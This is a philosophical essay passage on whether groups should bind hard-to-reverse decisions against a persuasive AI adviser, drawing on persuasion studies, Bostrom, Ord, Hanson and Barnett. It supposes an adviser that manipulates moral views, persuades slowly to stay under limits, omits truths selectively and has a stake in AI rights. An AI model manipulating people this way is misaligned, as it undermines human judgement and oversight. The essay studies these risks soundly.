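Because reversibility is a poor guide to the chance of manipulation, a group could test for manipulation more directly by looking at how the view arose, how fast it changed, or whether people reach it without the AI adviser.

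Examining how a view arose comes closest to testing for manipulation itself, but the group cannot do this by asking its members. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 British participants an everyday dilemma, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer at $300. An AI system recommended the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons moved them no further. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

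So the participants checked the advice, but only for obvious nonsense. They rated the system as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons, although the reasons did not make its advice more persuasive. In another of the three experiments, with 490 participants, some people first received useless advice from the same system, such as a proposal to hold daily interpretive dance sessions with unhelpful colleagues. The system's later moral advice influenced them as much as it influenced people who had received sensible answers. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. Someone who defers in this way may later say sincerely that the reasons were convincing.

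People are no better at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims made by the AI and the humans. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, more than anyone could look up in 14 minutes.

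Outsiders with the transcripts could do much better. They can check 37 claims at their own pace, and in Hong Kong a quick look at the chatbot's instructions would have settled the matter. The group could also slow the adviser down. An AI system that wrote at a debater's speed and length made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, but participants felt they learned less from it than from the faster system. Outsiders would struggle with an adviser that said only true things but chose which ones to say, because they would have to know what it had left out.

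Speed is easier to measure, since a group can tell whether it has reversed a moral view within a month. It could require a pause whenever opinion moves faster than some limit. The decay results suggest that a pause would work well against one-off persuasion, since about six-sevenths of the AI's effect on political views had faded after five to ten months. But the limit would also delay people who changed their minds within a week after reading the testimony of enslaved people. An adviser could also stay under the limit by persuading slowly, and at one point a month it could still move opinion by 60 points in five years.

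The remaining test is whether people reach the same view without the adviser. The group could learn this from members it has kept from using the adviser, like half of the thousand volunteers in the earlier example. An adviser would find this test hard to fake, but any conclusion that only the adviser could have found would fail it. The test also needs people who can still judge unaided. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who judged news items with an AI system's help for four weeks. After each session they judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these fell by about 8 percentage points from one session to the next. Fatigue may explain part of the drop. If dependence explains the rest, members who stop consulting the adviser for a while are poor substitutes for members who have never used it.

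An easier version would replace the adviser instead of removing it. A group could follow the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots with opposite principles and found that each persuaded some of them. The group would give half its members an adviser that argues for a new moral conclusion and the other half one that argues against it. If both halves accepted the conclusion, one would have done so despite its adviser's arguments. If each half followed its own adviser, the group would know that the arguments had not settled the question, though one side might still be right. The test fails if both advisers share a bias, which is likely when the same company trained them.

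None of these tests replaces reversibility, because none of them measures how much is at stake. The group can still act on a suspicious view about the wording of an anthem. It would get more from the tests by applying them first to changes that affect its own later judgement, such as the textbook contract and appointments to panels, even when those changes are easy to undo, because the reversibility rule alone would let them through untested.

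### Whether undoing a change exposes manipulation

A good reply to this is that a reversible change is an experiment, which produces evidence that argument cannot. If the adviser talked the delegates into a bad charter, they will see courts that work badly and families who are worse off, and they can repeal it and look again at how they were persuaded. In the table, adopting a reversible charter beats waiting with the adviser at every value of m. On this view, a society learns from the free class whether its adviser is trustworthy, so it would be foolish to bind that class.

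Records of real use give the reply some support. In *Who's in Charge?*, the users who regretted what they had done had mostly sent messages drafted by the AI to partners, relatives and former partners. They learned of their mistake quickly because the other person was hurt, argued back or blocked them. Users with elaborate false beliefs met no such reaction, and most kept the beliefs. The contrast is partly an artefact, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action. Still, it fits the common experience that people notice a mistake when they meet resistance.

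Moral changes often lack that push. A law that denies protection to some kind of animal or AI system may run smoothly for everyone who can complain. The group would then have to rely on its members' moral judgement of the results, which the adviser can influence as it did the original decision. Even the consequences need interpreting, and a persuasive adviser could attribute the slow courts to the old system and the unhappy families to the transition. It might sometimes be correct.

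The reply works best when the people who review the change do not live with the adviser. Suppose the delegates adopt the reversible charter now, and an independent panel with a 0.1 chance of capture decides on repeal. This is worth 52.4, slightly more than the 51 from waiting away from the adviser, because it avoids the loss from delay. If the panel's members have to live under the charter and hear the adviser explain its effects, and their chance of capture rises to 0.3, the trial is worth about 45 and the delegates should have waited.

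## The costs of waiting and of binding

In the charter example, the delegates lose 5 units by waiting, but the calculation does not account for who bears the loss or whether it can be recovered. Some losses from delay are as permanent as a bad charter. Suppose the adviser recommends that a neglected group of patients should have a right to treatment, and the convention spends three years checking whether it could withdraw the right later. A patient who dies in the second year gains nothing when the convention approves it. People imprisoned under an unjust law do not get the years back when parliament repeals it. The reversibility rule requires a group to consider how hard a change would be to undo, but not how hard it would be to undo the effects of leaving things as they are.

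### How much a delay can lose

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many potential lives humanity would lose by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the settlers were minds running on computers built around the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

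Bostrom still concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, and one percentage point of extra risk that the future never happens loses at least as much.

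Defenders of delay use the same argument for AI. In a February 2024 addition to his forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, listed reasons for delaying AI that he found weak, including the claim that delay preserves option value. A commenter, emre kaplan, defended that claim, arguing that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about it, so raising the chance of a utopia instead of a mediocre future by 2 per cent matters far more than reaching the utopia ten years sooner.

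By this reasoning, it is hard to say when to stop waiting. If the future lasts a billion years, another year of waiting uses up about a billionth of it, so waiting is worthwhile as long as that year raises the chance of a good outcome by more than a billionth. Nobody could measure so small a gain, so nobody could show that waiting was no longer worthwhile.

In practice, the danger of the waiting period itself sets the limit. If each year carries a one in a thousand chance that a war or a reckless group permanently ruins the future, a year of reflection must improve the outlook by up to a tenth of a percentage point to make up for that risk. At that rate, a society would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the ten thousand years of reflection that MacAskill thought would have almost no downside. This is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection.

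### The people alive in the meantime

The case for long delays also depends on counting people who may never exist. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who holds this view has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

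Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this second case. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, then launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

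which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is mostly a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases he favours moving quickly to the point where people could build superintelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. He leaves the interests of possible future people to later work.

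Concern for people alive today does not have to lead to this conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

The reversibility rule would presumably bind the launch of a superintelligence, so how much harm the rule does depends on which of Bostrom's arguments a group accepts. If the group gives full weight to future people, a few decades of delay do almost no harm. If it counts only people alive today, delay could do great harm, because by Bostrom's figure 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die during the delay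 at the present rate, though it would not have saved all of them.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one point would save 80 million lives on average. If we count only lives and assume that deaths would stop the day superintelligence arrived, each point therefore justifies a delay of about 15 months.

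Barnett also denies that Bostrom's 2003 argument applies to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation and might settle the galaxies. On this view, the catastrophe would kill eight billion people but would not prevent the vast number of lives that might have followed. But people would want the long reflection to answer questions like whether a civilisation of AI systems would be as good as a human one. Anyone who risked the replacement because they thought it would be as good would be staking humanity's survival on a moral conclusion that nobody could revise afterwards.

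His other demand is harder to meet. He argues that defenders of delay must show that it would put the world on a lastingly better path, not merely postpone a transition that happens anyway. This demand applies to any binding, since a delay gains nothing unless the people who decide later know more or judge better.

### Would the rule have stopped the Industrial Revolution?

In the 2024 exchange, Barnett replied to emre kaplan that all actions are in a sense irreversible, and that large changes are usually less reversible than small ones. He thought the argument from option value was therefore a general case for delaying large changes, and that it would have held up the Industrial Revolution and much social and moral progress. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, answered that people at the time could not have used the extra information from a delay, but that if they could have, delay might have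 been right. On this view, caution could still have been the correct attitude beforehand, even though the good result is easy to see in hindsight.

The reversibility rule would probably not have stopped the Industrial Revolution, because people built one mill or railway at a time. A group that assessed each one separately would have let nearly all of them through, but it might have bound the later ones if it had measured the total change from a fixed starting point.

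Barnett's 2026 essay adds that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. These examples support leaving a technology free as long as people can survive its failures and correct them, as engineers can redesign an aeroplane after a crash. The examples are weaker evidence about a technology whose failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

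### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson, who warned that a power strong enough to protect the reflection might freeze values, had earlier argued that the reflection would itself require a kind of freeze. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that small local choices are often correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they routinely add up to broad changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve to be called world government.

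He also expects that people living under the freeze would get used to a static world of debate about values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the freeze required a strong consensus, any small group could block its end, and it might last forever. In that case people would have lost the will to reverse the restriction, even though no adviser had manipulated them.

Ord answers such critics by saying he would hold back only radical technologies and choices, and anyone who adopts the reversibility rule would give the same answer. Hanson partly concedes the point, allowing that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the twenty court laws show why the answer is incomplete. A group that judges each step alone permits the gradual changes Hanson describes, while a group that measures all changes together needs something like the oversight he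 fears. A short list of abilities that people must keep, such as the ability to remove their government, would need much less policing than a general ban on drift, though more than the rule first seems to need.

Binding only changes that are irreversible in principle might avoid this choice, but only by binding very little, because people with unlimited money and cooperation could reverse almost anything short of extinction. In practice, how hard a change is to undo depends on how much the reversal costs and how many people must agree to it.

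Another answer to Hanson is that the alternatives may be worse. A stagnant society that goes on debating is better than extinction or a permanent tyranny, and people lived with very slow change for most of history. This is a reason to prefer the long reflection only to those alternatives, and a reflection that never ended would also be a lock-in.

Other critics doubt that people could begin the reflection without first making irreversible decisions. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the example of creating a global government to remove the risk of nuclear war. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. The reversibility rule carries less of this risk because it leaves most research and ordinary lawmaking alone.

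### Why the rule favours some reforms over others

A parliament that refuses rights to AI systems this year can grant them next year, but one that grants them may be unable to take them back. The rule therefore treats the refusal as easy to undo and binds only the grant, however many years the exclusion has lasted. Parliament can reverse its refusal, but if the systems that exist this year can be harmed, nothing it does next year will undo that harm.

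The same holds for most reforms that admit new members to a political community. Women's right to vote was hard to withdraw largely because women could vote against withdrawing it. This protection is a large part of what makes such a right worth having, but under the rule it also counts against the reform.

Barnett argued for legal rights for AI systems in April 2024. He expects AI systems that do not share human goals to ask for these rights and then work, trade and own property within existing institutions, and he thinks this could benefit humans too. He also thinks such systems will probably be conscious, and that they will largely share human moral concepts because they learn from human data. He would give them some control of the future as willingly as he would give it to human children who may not share his values.

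Suppose a group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain kind of AI system can be harmed in ways that matter morally. If it can, each year without rights does 10 units of harm. If it cannot, rights that nobody can withdraw do 100 units of harm, because people have given up control of much of their economy without any benefit. A temporary grant that does end does only 5. Suppose also that research will settle the question in ten years. The table shows each choice's loss compared with making the right decision today.

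| Choice | Loss if the systems can be harmed (20%) | Loss if they cannot (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rights now | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| No rights for ten years, then decide | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten-year grant, with a 10% chance that nobody can end it | 0 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Ten-year grant, with a 50% chance that nobody can end it | 0 | 52.5 | 42 |

On these invented figures, a temporary grant is better than exclusion as long as the chance of being unable to end it is below about 21 per cent. A group that kept the threshold of 12.5 from the charter example would bind even the better version of the grant, because that threshold was based on a loss of 5 from delay, and here the loss is 20. If research never settles the question, exclusion keeps losing an expected 2 units a year, and after 40 years it has lost as much as permanent rights would have.

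Ending the grant could be difficult even if the systems never had a vote. If Barnett is right about how they would use their rights, by the tenth year they would have jobs, savings and contracts, and their employers and customers would suffer if those contracts became void. Owners could also make millions of copies during the trial, and parliament would then be taking rights away from far more systems than it had granted them to.

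The adviser also has an interest in the answer, since it is an AI system and the grant might cover it. Its owner, however, may profit from AI systems that have no rights and need no pay. These interests are a further reason to leave such judgements to people who have not relied on the adviser.

Parliament could make the grant easier to end by capping the number of copies it covers and putting the systems' earnings in trusts whose terms set out what happens when the grant ends. It could also make the exclusion easier to undo by requiring owners to store a copy of each system instead of deleting it. People could then restart the systems later, although that would not undo any suffering that had already happened.

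### Testing the rule for status quo bias

The rule's caution might be only a preference for the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one survey they cite, researchers offered Californian electricity customers with reliable service and those with unreliable service the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose what the other group had. The customers with unreliable service favoured their own by almost exactly the same split.

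Bostrom and Ord propose asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. When something can take many values, only a few can be better than everything close to them, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of these. Their main example is human intelligence, which many people object to raising safely but few would want to lower.

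A group could ask the same about the legal protection it gives animals or AI systems. If more protection would be bad, would less be good? Defenders of the reversibility rule can answer that they do not claim the present level is best. They may believe that more protection is probably better and still wait, because it would be hard to withdraw. Bostrom and Ord accept such answers when the costs of changing are real. For instance, the United States may be right not to adopt the metric system, because switching could cost more than it gains. But they warn that people easily exaggerate these costs, which come only once, while the benefits are permanent.

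Their Double Reversal Test removes most of these answers. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Nobody would add poison to stop this. So, they argue, there is a strong initial case for taking the therapy even without the poison.

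Suppose a trade treaty is about to remove a tenth of farm animals' legal protection, and parliament can pass a permanent law that makes up the difference. When the treaty later ends, protection will rise above its old level unless parliament weakens its law. Members who would pass the law and would not weaken it afterwards have reason to pass it today, even without a treaty. They could still hold back because the law is hard to undo, but they should then be able to say what they expect to learn by waiting.

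The rule's result also depends on where a society starts. Suppose that one country excludes AI systems from legal rights and another includes them, and both have the same evidence. Withdrawing rights can be as hard to undo as granting them, because owners may delete the systems once the law allows it. The rule therefore binds the change in both countries, and each keeps the law it has. This is consistent, since either change could be hard to undo, but at most one country can be right.

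Bostrom and Ord designed the test for things that vary by degree, and they note that its results are less definite for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. They also note that it does not always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. A permanent charter is a large, all-or-nothing change, so the test has little bearing on the case for binding it. It applies much better to gradual reforms and to the group's chosen threshold. If members think the threshold should be neither higher nor lower, they should be able to show the calculation behind it.

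Status quo bias would also make a trial hard to end, just as it made the reform hard to start. After ten years, rights for AI systems would be normal, and some people would want to keep them for that reason alone.

### Applying the rule to itself

A binding is itself a change, which people make with the values they have at the time. If nobody can lift it, it is hard to undo, so a group that applied the rule consistently would have to delay adopting it and would be unprotected in the meantime. If an ordinary vote can lift the binding, the adviser only has to persuade enough people to vote that way.

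The choice between a permanent ban and one that ends can be put into numbers. Suppose that a change is worth +100 if it is right and −100 if it is wrong, and that it is right with probability p. A permanent ban is worth 0. If the ban ends after some years, the members then decide. If their judgement is sound, they adopt the change only if it is right. If it is captured, which has probability m, they adopt it anyway. Leaving out the cost of delay, a ban that ends is worth

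100p − 100m(1 − p),

which is better than a permanent ban when m is less than p / (1 − p). If the members think the change is more likely right than wrong, this always holds. If they give it a 20 per cent chance of being right, the ban should end only if the chance of capture is below 25 per cent. At 2 per cent, the chance of capture would have to be below about 2 per cent as well.

A permanent ban therefore makes sense only when people are nearly certain that a change is wrong. But p is their own estimate, and moral progress has often meant discovering that such estimates were badly mistaken. Aristotle would presumably have given the abolition of slavery a very low p, so under this formula he should have permanently banned abolition.

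If every binding expires, a patient adviser knows when the protection will end and can spend years preparing people for that date. Suppose that at each review there is a 5 per cent chance that people with captured judgement wrongly lift a ban. The chance of this happening within a century is about 64 per cent with a review every five years, and about 19 per cent with a review every 25 years. But with the longer interval, a mistaken ban could last 25 years before anyone reconsidered it. The adviser would also have more time to influence people between reviews, so the chance of a wrong decision at each review might be higher.

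The group also needs a rule for reviews that end in deadlock. A ban that continues until people vote to lift it protects better against a persuasive adviser, but it brings back Hanson's worry that a minority could prolong it indefinitely. A ban that lapses unless people renew it avoids that problem but gives less protection against the adviser. The group could choose between them by asking who would be harmed by further delay. Another twenty years without settlement probes would harm few people, if any, so that ban should continue after a deadlock. A ban on extending rights may leave its victims unprotected for those twenty years, so it is better to let it lapse, at least for narrow and temporary grants. To make this choice, members would need only a rough probability that AI systems can suffer, as in the table.

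They would have to choose these terms before consulting the adviser, when they know least about what they are restricting. This is one reason to hold the first review early. Another is that the adviser would have had less time to influence them. As with a renewable constitution, no later term should be longer than the first.
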